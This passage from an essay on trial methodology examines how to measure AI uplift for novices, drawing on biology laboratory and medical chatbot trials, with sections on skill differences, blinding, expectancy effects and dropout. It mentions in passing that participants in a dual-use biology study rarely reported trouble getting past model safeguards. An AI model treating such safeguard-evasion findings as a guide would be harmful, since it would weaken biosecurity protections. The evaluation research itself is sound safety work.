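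| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

Participants' omissions probably explain much of the drop between the first two columns of figures. The team read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants failed to use much of the help the models gave them. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users gave one in their answer, so at least 31% must have seen a relevant condition and left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

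People in the control arm were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the AI users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the AI users succeeded, about 47% of the control arm did. Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms in the choice of care. Weak elicitation explains why the AI users did worse than the models they were using, but it can't by itself explain why they did worse than people without a chatbot. The chatbot probably replaced something more useful, perhaps the health service's website.

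The trial is limited by its use of models from 2024 and by its weak incentives. Participants earned a flat £2.25 for thinking about an illness they did not have, so they had little reason to work hard. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions, and participants listed only 1.33 on average.

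Bean and colleagues tried two ways of finding these failures without recruiting participants, and neither worked well. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The team also had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which situations real people would find hard.

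### Novices with AI on eight sets of biology tasks

Novices benefited much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* than in the 153-person laboratory trial, though the participants with AI had models of the same generation. SecureBio ran this study of computer-based tasks with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The team reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

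The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because the team describes its interval that way. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large improvement. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it.

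The ten participants who answered the written and multiple-choice questions alternated between working with AI and without it. As in a crossover trial, this makes differences in ability matter less, but what people learn from the AI can carry over to questions they answer without it. However, the questions they answered with AI were not chosen at random, as they would be in a crossover trial. The 47 people with a technical background were each randomly assigned to do a coding task with or without AI. On one coding task, people with AI averaged 78% and people without it 17%, while on another both groups scored zero. Only about 15 people did each coding task, so the randomised results are imprecise.

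The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, and novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 63% and 42%. The models had one attempt at each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, internet access and several models. The novices would have scored higher if they had copied a good model's answers.

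Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception, with novices using AI scoring 28% and the best model alone 21%. This comparison may overstate how well the novices did, because a few of them found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data for it early. Another exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it (53% and 58%). The team had given everyone the key research paper for that exercise, and suggests that this removed the need to search the literature, which AI would otherwise have helped with.

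Of the novices who used AI, 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who checks a correct answer may reject it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That pattern would not hold on tasks where the models are often wrong, as they were about materials in the laboratory trial.

The participants were also not typical in their skill with AI, as some had experience testing language models and writing prompts. The models' safeguards do not seem to have hindered them much. The team reports that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But it used a language model to look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so the figure shows only that few people mentioned a problem. Asking each participant directly would have given stronger evidence.

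### Who gains most from the same tool

If skill with AI matters, people with more of it should gain more from the same model. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, gives some support for this. The trial randomly assigned 673 final-year German IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools to work either with ChatGPT or without the internet. After the same baseline task, everyone did one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two designed to go beyond it, at the level of a junior software or network engineer.

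ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. The gain was larger on the curriculum task, where apprentices earned about 66% of the available points with AI and 22% without it, according to etailment's *Ifo-Studie* (2026). Some of the improvement came from people attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. The control arm had no internet, as in German vocational exams, so these figures include help that a search engine could have given.

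Brosch and colleagues found that the gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-reported AI literacy was above the median. The difference was mainly related to their answers to survey questions about using AI effectively, and less to their answers about how the technology works. Apprentices' earlier education made no systematic difference. The researchers had named AI literacy as one of two main subgroup analyses when they registered the trial as *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), so they did not pick the result from many possible subgroups afterwards.

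Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each half of the apprentices, so the trial can estimate how much AI helped those with high AI literacy and those with low AI literacy. It does not show why the two effects differ. People who rate themselves as good with AI may also be more interested in computers or more confident in general, so teaching the others to write better prompts might not close the gap.

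*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. The study randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Skill in interacting with AI predicted who gained from the model, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Even if everyone in a trial knows equally little about biology, some people in the AI arm can therefore get far more help than others.

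### Training and use in the laboratory trial

Before random assignment, everyone in the 153-person trial received four hours of training meant to reduce differences in their skill with AI. The training covered prompting, tools for reading images and documents, and ways to deal with false answers. Its exercises were only loosely related to biology and used no examples from the study's tasks. The trial therefore measured how AI affects novices who have had a short general introduction to it.

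Participants used the models very differently. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image, although the training had shown them how. A photograph could have given the model details that they couldn't put into words, since a novice who can't tell whether her cells are healthy may not know how to describe them.

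Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use of the models and success in cell culture, the only core task with enough successes for this kind of analysis. The odds ratio for success was 1.39 for heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). They interpret this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to more success.

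The data are too weak for that conclusion. The interval for heavier use includes both a 29% fall in the odds of success and a near tripling. More importantly, participants chose how much to use the models, so the comparison between heavy and light users is not randomised. People who are stuck have more reason to ask for help, which can hide a real benefit of heavier use.

In an invented example, an AI arm has 60 able participants and 60 weaker ones, and heavy use of the AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

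| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Able participants | 50 people, 70% succeed | 10 people, 90% succeed |
| Weaker participants | 10 people, 40% succeed | 50 people, 60% succeed |
| All | 39 of 60 succeed (65%) | 39 of 60 succeed (65%) |

Heavy and light users succeeded equally often, even though heavy use helped every group that tried it, so comparing them hides the benefit. Such a comparison can also make a useless AI look helpful if strong students choose to use it. Adjusting for measured ability reduces both problems, but it is hard to measure students' motivation or whether they were stuck.

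Researchers could test the effect of use by, for example, reminding a randomly chosen half of the AI arm to upload photographs. Suppose the reminder raises the share who do so from 60% to 90%, and raises success from 69% to 75%. Using the same formula that corrects for contamination, the effect of uploading is 6 / 0.3 = 20 percentage points for the people whom the reminder persuaded. This assumes that the reminder helps only by getting people to upload photographs.

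Practice alone does not seem to have solved the problem. Between the second and the eighth week, participants in the AI arm came to think the models were helping them less, while those in the control arm increasingly believed that AI would have helped. This could mean that participants in the AI arm never learned to use the models well, or just as easily that they learned, correctly, how often the models were wrong.

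### Ways to deal with differences in skill

The simplest option is to give applicants a short test of how well they use AI on an unrelated subject and admit only those who pass. If researchers do this before random assignment, the comparison remains fair, and fewer people in the AI arm use the tool poorly. However, the results then apply only to novices who are already good with AI. These people may also be better at finding things online, which would raise the success rate in the control arm too.

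Training lets a trial keep a broader range of people, but its timing matters. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants in which the treatment was access to ChatGPT plus training in using it for data science. The treated consultants scored higher on three tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Because the treatment combined access with training, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Training both arms before assignment, as in the laboratory trial, avoids this problem, but it teaches the control arm to use a tool that the rules forbid, so it becomes more important to block their access effectively.

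Four hours of training is short compared with 156 hours of laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials could train people more thoroughly and more often. If only the AI arm attends extra sessions during the trial, the control arm should get equivalent coaching in searching the internet.

One arm of a trial may by chance contain more of the skilled AI users, and stratified randomisation addresses this. Researchers measure participants' skill, group people by score and randomise within each group, so both arms get the same mix. They should measure skill before the trial starts, because weeks of using a chatbot could change how people rate themselves. Stratifying makes the estimate a little more precise but doesn't improve participants' skill with AI.

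A trial may also be too small to detect whether skilled users gain more. If researchers split the participants into equal halves, the standard error of each half's estimated effect is about √2 times that of the whole trial. Subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so it is about twice as large as for the overall effect. For cell culture, the overall standard error was about 7.8 points, so the standard error of the difference between halves would be about 15.5. The estimated effects would have to differ by about 30 points to be significantly different in a conventional two-sided test. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior experience with language models changed the effect on cell culture and found no significant difference (P = 0.12), but their trial could have missed a substantial one.

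A more ambitious option is to have an expert in prompting help the participants. This should bring the AI arm closest to what the model can do, but the trial then measures a novice, a model and an expert together. If the expert knows biology, the help may come from the expert rather than the AI. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a prompting expert with no background in the task, by writing a fixed set of prompts in advance, or by building an interface that prompts participants to add missing information and upload photographs.

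### Typical use or best use

Researchers disagree about which kind of user a trial should represent. Some think it should show what ordinary people do with a model, including their mistakes. Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots on diverse, real users before release. Expert coaching would defeat the purpose of such a test, because the chatbot has to work even for patients who leave out symptoms.

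The case for testing best use is stronger when the concern is misuse, because a person with a dangerous project may spend months learning to get good answers, and a few such people can do great harm. Skill can also improve over time. In the German trial, 84% of apprentices already used AI at vocational school, but only 16% learned there how to use it properly, according to etailment, which left plenty of room for improvement. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at using AI as they become more familiar with it, and caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. It also remains unclear whether student volunteers can stand in for malicious actors at all.

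Best use is hard to define, however, because someone can always argue that a better prompt, more training or a better interface would have produced more uplift. No negative result would then be conclusive. With enough expert help, participants also effectively stop being novices. Researchers testing best use therefore need to set limits in advance, such as 40 hours of training and a named set of tools.

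If ordinary novices gain a lot from a model, well-trained ones would probably gain at least as much, so there is little need to test them. But well-trained novices might gain a great deal even if ordinary ones gain nothing. A negative result from typical users is therefore weak reassurance about misuse, and it gets weaker as people become more skilled with AI. Better models could also weaken it by requiring less skill. For example, a model that reliably asked users for details they had not thought to mention, as a doctor asks patients about symptoms, would make up for some of what they leave out.

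A trial can measure the effects of both AI and training in its use by having three arms: the internet alone, the internet with AI, and the internet with AI and intensive training in using it. Comparing the two AI arms would show how much participants gain from learning to use AI better, which no existing comparison of heavy and light users can show. However, the estimates would be less precise than in a two-arm trial of the same size. Dividing 153 people into three arms leaves 51 in each and raises the standard error of every comparison between two arms by about 22%. When a team studying misuse can run only two arms, the better choice is to train everyone thoroughly before random assignment, because a null result would then be harder to blame on the participants' lack of skill.

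## Blinding and the effect of expectations

Participants also bring opinions about AI to a trial, and they know which arm they are in. In a drug trial, the control arm usually gets a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one, so patients can't tell which they have. But researchers couldn't keep participants from knowing, over eight weeks, whether they had a chatbot.

Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which arm. It can apply to four groups, and each kind prevents a different bias:

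- Blinding participants prevents expectancy effects, which are changes in performance caused by what people believe about the treatment.
- Blinding the staff who run the sessions prevents them from giving one arm more help or encouragement.
- Blinding assessors prevents them from scoring one arm's work more generously.
- Blinding analysts prevents them from choosing, out of several reasonable analyses, the one that gives the result they hoped for.

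An uplift trial can usually blind everyone except the participants. Psychotherapy trials have the same problem, since patients know whether they are seeing a therapist.

### How knowing the arm changes behaviour

A patient who believes in a pill may report less pain even if the pill does nothing. In a laboratory, participants' beliefs can affect an outcome such as cell survival only by changing what they do.

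| What the participant does | Arm | Effect on that arm's success | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries harder or longer because she expects the AI to get her through | AI | Raises it | Too high |
| Trusts the AI too much and stops checking or looking elsewhere | AI | Lowers it | Too low |
| Loses heart because she didn't get the AI | Control | Lowers it | Too high |
| Works harder to prove she doesn't need the AI | Control | Raises it | Too low |

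Persistence could matter a lot in the 153-person trial because participants had unlimited attempts at each task. Someone who expects a chatbot to solve her problem may try a fifth time after four failures. Participants may also have relied too much on the chatbot. Those in the AI arm made fewer internet searches than those in the control arm, and whether this helped or harmed them would depend on how good the chatbot's answers were.

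The training may have made disappointment worse in the control arm, because the team taught everyone to use AI and then barred half of them from using it. Some disappointed participants may drop out, which creates a separate problem of missing results. Others may work harder than they would have if nobody had mentioned AI, a response methodologists call compensatory rivalry.

These effects can partly cancel out. Suppose 50% of people succeed without AI and the model's advice adds 10 percentage points. In the AI arm, enthusiasm adds 3 points and over-reliance takes away 4, so 59% succeed. In the control arm, discouragement takes away 2 points and rivalry adds 5, so 53% succeed. The trial measures an uplift of 6 points instead of 10. With different numbers it could measure 14, so researchers can't assume that expectations always make AI look better.

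Paskov and colleagues list expectancy effects among the problems known from other fields that the properties of frontier AI amplify. One likely reason is that almost every participant has already used a chatbot or heard strong claims about what chatbots can do, whereas few patients have an opinion about a new drug.

### Experiments with AI that doesn't exist

Researchers can measure the effect of belief by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments of this kind, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles either with no system or with an interface they believed an AI was adapting to them. The puzzles were equally difficult for everyone.

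Participants who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had done better. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at word puzzles have good reason to expect to do well. The experiments clearly show that describing an AI can raise expectations, but the evidence that higher expectations improve performance is weaker.

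Telling participants that an AI isn't very good may not lower their expectations of it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) gave people a task in which they had to tell letters apart. They told some participants that an AI would adapt the interface to improve their performance, and others that it would make their performance worse. In fact, there was no AI. Participants expected to do well under both descriptions, and on average they did somewhat better when they thought an AI was present, whichever description they had heard. A replication confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations.

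These experiments used short computer tasks, where a little more concentration can raise a score immediately. A novice needs more than concentration to work out which materials to order for molecular cloning. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people expect a lot from AI and that a warning may not change this, but they can't be used to estimate how many percentage points belief adds to success in a laboratory.

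### How the laboratory trial blinded everyone else

Hong and colleagues blinded the investigators, the statistician, the data analysts and all study staff except two coordinators. An independent statistician ran the random assignment and uploaded the list of assignments directly to the study database, which hid it from the staff.

Each participant had a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for everyday use in the laboratory and a secret four-letter code for labelling samples. A scientist who knew that Wise Wolf was in the AI arm therefore couldn't tell which cells were Wise Wolf's.

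The two unblinded coordinators collected and delivered the samples but took no part in designing the study, assessing the results or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms into batches before testing, because the timing of samples arriving together from one room could have revealed their arm.

Many of the measurements also left little room for judgement. A machine counted the cells, for example, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. Even an assessor who guessed which arm a participant was in would have had trouble changing those results.

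The staff's blinding was probably less secure than the assessors'. The arms worked in separate rooms, and anyone entering the AI arm's room could presumably have seen chatbots on the screens. This matters less than in many trials, because staff gave neither arm technical help, but they could still have been more encouraging in one room than in the other.

Hong and colleagues don't report testing the blinding by asking staff or assessors to guess which arm people were in. Macdonald, Madigan and colleagues describe how the original 2001 version of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for medical trials, included measuring the success of blinding, but the practice is no longer standard.

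### What the team changed before learning the arms

The team revised several rules after registering the trial, all before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm:

- On the second day, it added an easier standard for micropipetting, an error of up to 10%, which allowed people to move on to other tasks. Few had managed the 5% required for success.
- Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, it cut the minimum yield for that task's intermediate milestone to a fifth of the original, to match what the supplied equipment could produce.
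- After the laboratory work ended, it cut the quantity of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. The materials it had supplied limited how much participants could make, so it set the new threshold to match what its own staff achieved.
- In the final analysis plan, it replaced the registered statistical test, a z-test, with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded.

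The team changed the virus threshold after participants had handed in all their samples, and virus production was part of the primary outcome. The change would look suspicious if the team had known which arm each participant was in. In an invented example, the AI arm leads by two people at the original threshold, leads by five at a fifth of it and trails by one at a tenth of it. A researcher who could see those numbers could pick the threshold that gave the result she wanted. If she saw only the combined number of successes, she could make the task easier or harder, but she couldn't tell which arm would benefit.

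The change of test affected the cell culture result, which many readers will care about. Replacing the z-test was reasonable because it relies on an approximation that works badly with only nine successes, the number for the primary outcome. But 95 people succeeded at cell culture, and the approximation works well there. In its simplest form, the z-test gives P = 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, while Fisher's exact test gives the 0.059 that Hong and colleagues published.

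The original test would have shown a statistically significant benefit of AI, so critics could have accused the team of hiding it if the team had switched tests after seeing the results by arm. The team switched before then, which rules out that motive, provided nobody had learned informally how the arms were doing. Both P values describe the same 53 and 42 successes, so a reader shouldn't find one much more convincing than the other.

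Blinding protects the comparison between the arms, but revising the threshold for success can still change how the result should be interpreted as a measure of real-world ability in both arms. With the lower threshold, participants "succeed" at virus production by making a fifth as much virus.

### What participants came to believe

Participants began with a high opinion of AI, rating the usefulness of language models in a fifth-session survey at 3.8 out of 5 in the AI arm and 4.0 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues also asked how much AI helped, or would have helped, with success, speed and the number of attempts. By the eighth week, belief in AI's helpfulness had fallen in the AI arm and risen in the control arm.

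The control arm had no new evidence about AI, so its growing belief probably came from struggling with the tasks and imagining that a chatbot would have made them easier. Neither arm's belief is a good measure of uplift, since the AI arm lost confidence in the models while doing better than the control arm on four of the five tasks.

The shift also changes which expectancy effects are likely. Enthusiasm could have made people in the AI arm try harder in the first weeks, when many were working on cell culture, but it would have had less effect by the end. Meanwhile, people in the control arm had more and more reason to feel they were missing out.

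If control participants lost heart or became competitive, their answers to a standard workload questionnaire might show it. Average effort ratings were 5.7 in both arms in the first week and fell to 5.1 in the AI arm and 5.4 in the control arm by the eighth. Average frustration ratings started at 5.1 in both arms and fell to 4.1 in the AI arm and 4.5 in the control arm. These gaps between the arms are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which typically differed from the average by about two points.

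That is mildly reassuring, but participants filled in the questionnaire only for tasks they reported working on, so a task's ratings exclude anyone too discouraged to start it. More people in the AI arm started the later tasks, which Hong and colleagues interpret as AI lowering the barriers to getting started. It may well have, by suggesting a first step, but people would also start more tasks if they merely believed that a chatbot would help them finish. The trial can't separate these two explanations.

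### When graders recognise AI prose

Written work can reveal which arm of a trial its author was in, unlike a dish of cells, which looks the same whoever grew it. Many uplift studies ask people to write a plan or answer questions, and then have experts grade the text. Even if the experts aren't told who used a model, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, they may be able to guess, because chatbot text often has tidy headings, long lists and an even, confident tone that a struggling novice wouldn't produce.

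Suppose graders think that 80% of the AI arm's answers and 20% of the control arm's came from a chatbot, and that they add 5 points out of 100 to any answer they think is AI-written. The AI arm gains 4 points on average and the control arm gains 1, so the bias is 3 points. In general,

bias = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *g*,

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of answers in the AI arm and the control arm that graders attribute to AI, and *g* is the number of points they add for it. A grader who dislikes AI writing has a negative *g* and makes the uplift look too small.

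Researchers can reduce this bias by having every answer from both arms rewritten in the same plain style before grading. If this brought the shares to 55% and 45%, the bias in the example would fall to half a point. The person or program doing the rewriting must not be given information about which arm an answer came from, and must not improve the content. Correcting mistakes would favour whichever arm made more of them, so researchers should have someone compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

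Rewriting also helps when graders give no thought to the trial arms but are impressed by good prose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length without improving the ability researchers want to measure.

Automatic scoring goes further by removing the grader, so opinions about who wrote an answer can't affect its score. It works only for tasks with answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions or code. Using a language model to grade essays doesn't solve the problem of grader bias, because the model may favour text that resembles its own.

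Researchers can also test whether graders were blind by asking them to guess the arm. A common measure, the Bang index, is calculated separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know".

Random guessing would give an index of 0, and an index of 1 means that every guess was right. If a grader reads 100 answers from the AI arm, guesses that 70 came from people with AI and 20 from people without it, and answers "don't know" for the other 10, the index is 0.5.

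A high blinding index in one arm can occur even when the blinding worked. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?* reports a Swiss trial in which one assessor's index was 0.27 for people who had the real treatment and −0.23 for the control group. An assessor who tends to guess "real treatment" for everybody produces this pattern. Graders may also guess correctly because one arm's work is better, so it helps to ask them what they based their guess on.

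### How much bias medical researchers have found

Medical researchers have far more data on blinding than AI researchers do. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments. The study, known as MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on one question.

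The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio in unblinded trials divided by the odds ratio in blinded ones. The odds ratios are defined so that a result below 1 means unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit of treatment.

| Who was unblinded | Who determined the outcome | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 95 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
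| Healthcare staff | Healthcare staff, through decisions such as readmission | 173 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare staff | Blinded observers or patients | 91 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Assessors | Assessors, using some judgement | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear average effect of blinding, whoever was blinded. Unblinded assessors also did not exaggerate effects more when the outcome depended more on their judgement. But the intervals are wide, and researchers chose whether to blind their trials, so blinding was not assigned at random. Some trials may also have been misclassified, which would hide a real difference. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend repeating the study and continuing to blind trials in the meantime.

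A better method is to have blinded and unblinded assessors score the same patients, as in the trials that *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* reviews. Everything else is identical, so any difference must come from the assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies of this type, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92), which means that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit. The result doesn't contradict MetaBLIND, whose interval for assessors extends down to 0.86.

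A bias of this size would be noticeable in an uplift trial but not overwhelming. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture. If AI had no effect and assessors favoured the AI arm by this much, about 59.0% of the AI arm would appear to succeed, a false uplift of 3.7 points. The observed difference was 13.6 points, and the blinded assessors had a machine to count the cells.

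For outcomes measured as scores rather than as success or failure, Pitre and colleagues cite one within-trial comparison in which unblinded assessors inflated the benefit by 0.2 standard deviations. In oral health, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found a similar gap of 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32) between trials that blinded both patients and assessors and trials that didn't. Graded essays are more like these outcomes than like cell counts, so blinding graders is well worth the effort.

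However, a claim of blinding isn't always easy to check. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't explain how they kept the assessors blinded. Another 26 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in, so any unblinded patient was effectively an unblinded assessor. The same is true of unblinded participants in an uplift study who are asked whether the AI helped.

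Whether participants know which group they are in seems to matter most when the outcome depends on what they report. In *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower in drug trials that didn't blind participants (ratio of odds ratios 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88).

The closest medical parallel to the laboratory trial is in the second row of the MetaBLIND table, which covers trials where patients knew their treatment but blinded observers determined the outcome. That row's estimate suggests little or no bias, but its interval is too wide to be reassuring. The laboratory trial's odds ratio for cell culture was 1.79 in favour of AI, and correcting it by the two ends of the interval gives a range of 1.23 to 2.49. Even this range may be too narrow, because a novice who stops trying will certainly fail, whereas a drug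 can work without any effort from the patient.

### Separating belief from help

A sham AI works for word puzzles because people can believe that an interface is adapting to them without seeing it do anything. A sham chatbot, however, would have to answer questions. Participants would notice within minutes if its answers were useless. Plausible wrong answers would worsen the control arm's performance and so exaggerate the real AI's benefit. In a laboratory, they could also be dangerous.

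A more practical option is to give both arms a working chatbot with the same interface, one running a new model and the other an older or weaker one. The team truthfully tells participants that they will get one of two models, but not which one. Both arms then start with similar expectations, and nobody feels left out. The interface has to hide the models' names, even when participants ask for them.

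Participants may still work out which model they have from the quality of its answers. This need not be a serious problem, because any confidence they gain from good answers is an effect of the model's ability. Researchers can ask participants to guess which model they have after the first session and again at the end. If most guess correctly before they have had time to judge the answers, something other than the quality of the answers has revealed the assignment.

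However, measuring the total uplift still requires a third arm with only internet access. Participants in that arm would know they had no AI, so expectations would again affect the comparison.

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations directly by randomising both the model people get and what they are told about it. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Told it is the newest model | Told it is an old model |
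|---|---|---|
| Given the new model | 64% | 60% |
| Given the old model | 54% | 50% |

The new model adds 10 points whatever people are told, and the description adds 4 points whichever model they have. A trial with honest labels would compare 64% with 50%, so its 14-point estimate of the new model's effect would include the 4 points from the description. Varying the description separately from the model requires deceiving half of the participants, so the trial needs ethical approval and participants need an explanation afterwards. The design also fails if participants ignore the description, as they did when Kloft and colleagues described an AI negatively. Researchers would have to check that the descriptions changed expectations before concluding that expectations made no difference.

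A cheaper option is to ask everyone, before random assignment, how much they expect AI to help. Researchers can then see whether the measured uplift is larger among those who expected more help. A survey in the fifth session, as in the laboratory trial, is too late for this, because participants already know their arm and have started to form a view of the tools. Adjusting the results for beliefs measured after assignment is also a mistake. If a model helps people and they notice, the adjustment removes part of the real effect along with the expectancy effect.

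Researchers can also make the control arm less disappointing, for example by promising its members free access to the AI tools after the trial. This costs little and gives them a reason to stay and keep trying, although it doesn't blind anyone.

### Whether expectations should count

Some would argue that the effect of expectations should count as part of the measured effect. Outside a trial, people who use a chatbot know they are using one. If confidence in it makes them persist through failures, access to the chatbot has changed what they can do. This matters for misuse, since a person might attempt something dangerous only because he believes an AI can guide him through it. A trial that removed this confidence would underestimate the effect of releasing the model.

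The argument is convincing for the AI arm, at least when the question is what happens if people get access, but not for the control arm. A person at home without a chatbot hasn't just been denied one by random assignment, so any discouragement or rivalry caused by that assignment exists only because of the trial. The argument also doesn't justify letting graders or analysts know which arm each participant was in, since their expectations have no counterpart in real use.

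Enthusiasm may fade even in the AI arm. Participants' faith in the models declined within eight weeks, so a one-hour study probably reflects more of the initial excitement than a longer one.

The distinction also affects how to respond to a result. If most of the uplift comes from a new model's advice, withholding that model or filtering its answers would prevent most of it. But if much of the uplift comes from confidence, people could get that part from any chatbot they believe in, including weaker ones already available.

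## Dropout and the choice of whom to count

A participant who is disappointed to have no AI may leave the trial. Attrition is the loss of participants after randomisation. Random assignment gives the arms a similar mix of people at the start, but participants decide whether to stay. If different kinds of people leave each arm, the arms are no longer comparable and confounding returns.

Dropout can bias the comparison even if both arms lose the same number of people. Suppose each arm starts with 50 strong students, 70% of whom succeed, and 50 weak students, 30% of whom succeed. The AI makes no difference to anyone's work. In the AI arm, 20 weak students leave because the chatbot's long answers confuse them. In the control arm, 20 strong students leave because they don't see the point of working without a chatbot.

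| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 strong, 50 weak | 50 strong, 50 weak |
| Leave | 20 weak | 20 strong |
| Remain | 50 strong, 30 weak | 30 strong, 50 weak |
| Succeed, of those who remain | 44 of 80 (55%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

Each arm lost a fifth of its members, and an AI that has no effect now appears to add 10 percentage points. If the strong students had left the AI arm and the weak students had left the control arm, the AI would appear to subtract 10 points.

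Researchers therefore need to know why people left as well as how many. *A systematic review considering the risk of bias in orthodontic RCTs* includes among its criteria whether both the dropout and the reasons for it were similar between groups. Comparing the numbers is easier than comparing the reasons. In the second of two online studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 7.9% of the control group left after random assignment, compared with 10.3% of the group that received a general warning and 11.6% of the group that received a specific one. The difference between the control and specific-warning groups had a P value of 0.064, so the team repeated its pooled analysis without the specific-warning group and got nearly the same result. This check was sensible, but comparing dropout rates would not reveal the problem in the invented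 example, where the rates are identical.

Losses before random assignment harm the comparison less than losses after it. In the first of the two studies, 36 people left before assignment and 21 after it. The 36 early departures made the sample smaller and perhaps less typical, but they couldn't make the groups differ, because nobody had been assigned yet.

### The 25 people who missed too many sessions

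In the 153-person laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues expected participants to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions and to stay for at least 90% of each four-hour session. Participants could also qualify by passing all five tasks early. In each arm, 64 people met this rule, while 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm did not. A three-person committee that didn't know which arm anyone was in decided who had met the rule.

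The team based its main analysis on the full analysis set, which counts all randomised participants in their assigned arm (intention to treat). It based a supporting analysis on the per-protocol set, which includes only the participants who followed the attendance and use rules. The conclusion about cell culture differed between the two analyses.

| Cell culture | Full analysis set | Per-protocol set |
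|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |
| Control arm | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |
| Risk difference (95% interval) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| One-sided P | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The risk ratio barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28, but the P value crossed the conventional threshold of 0.05. So a journalist could truthfully report either "no significant benefit" or "a significant benefit" from the same trial.

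Subtracting one column from the other shows that two of the 13 people excluded from the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture, as had two of the 12 excluded from the control arm. These 25 people showed no benefit from AI, probably because people who stop coming to a laboratory can't keep cells alive there, whether or not they have AI. Excluding them removed 11 failures from the AI arm and 10 from the control arm, and left a slightly larger difference between the arms.

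The choice of analysis set made little difference to the other results. All nine people who completed the three core tasks were in the per-protocol set, so the P value for the primary outcome changed only from 0.759 to 0.754.

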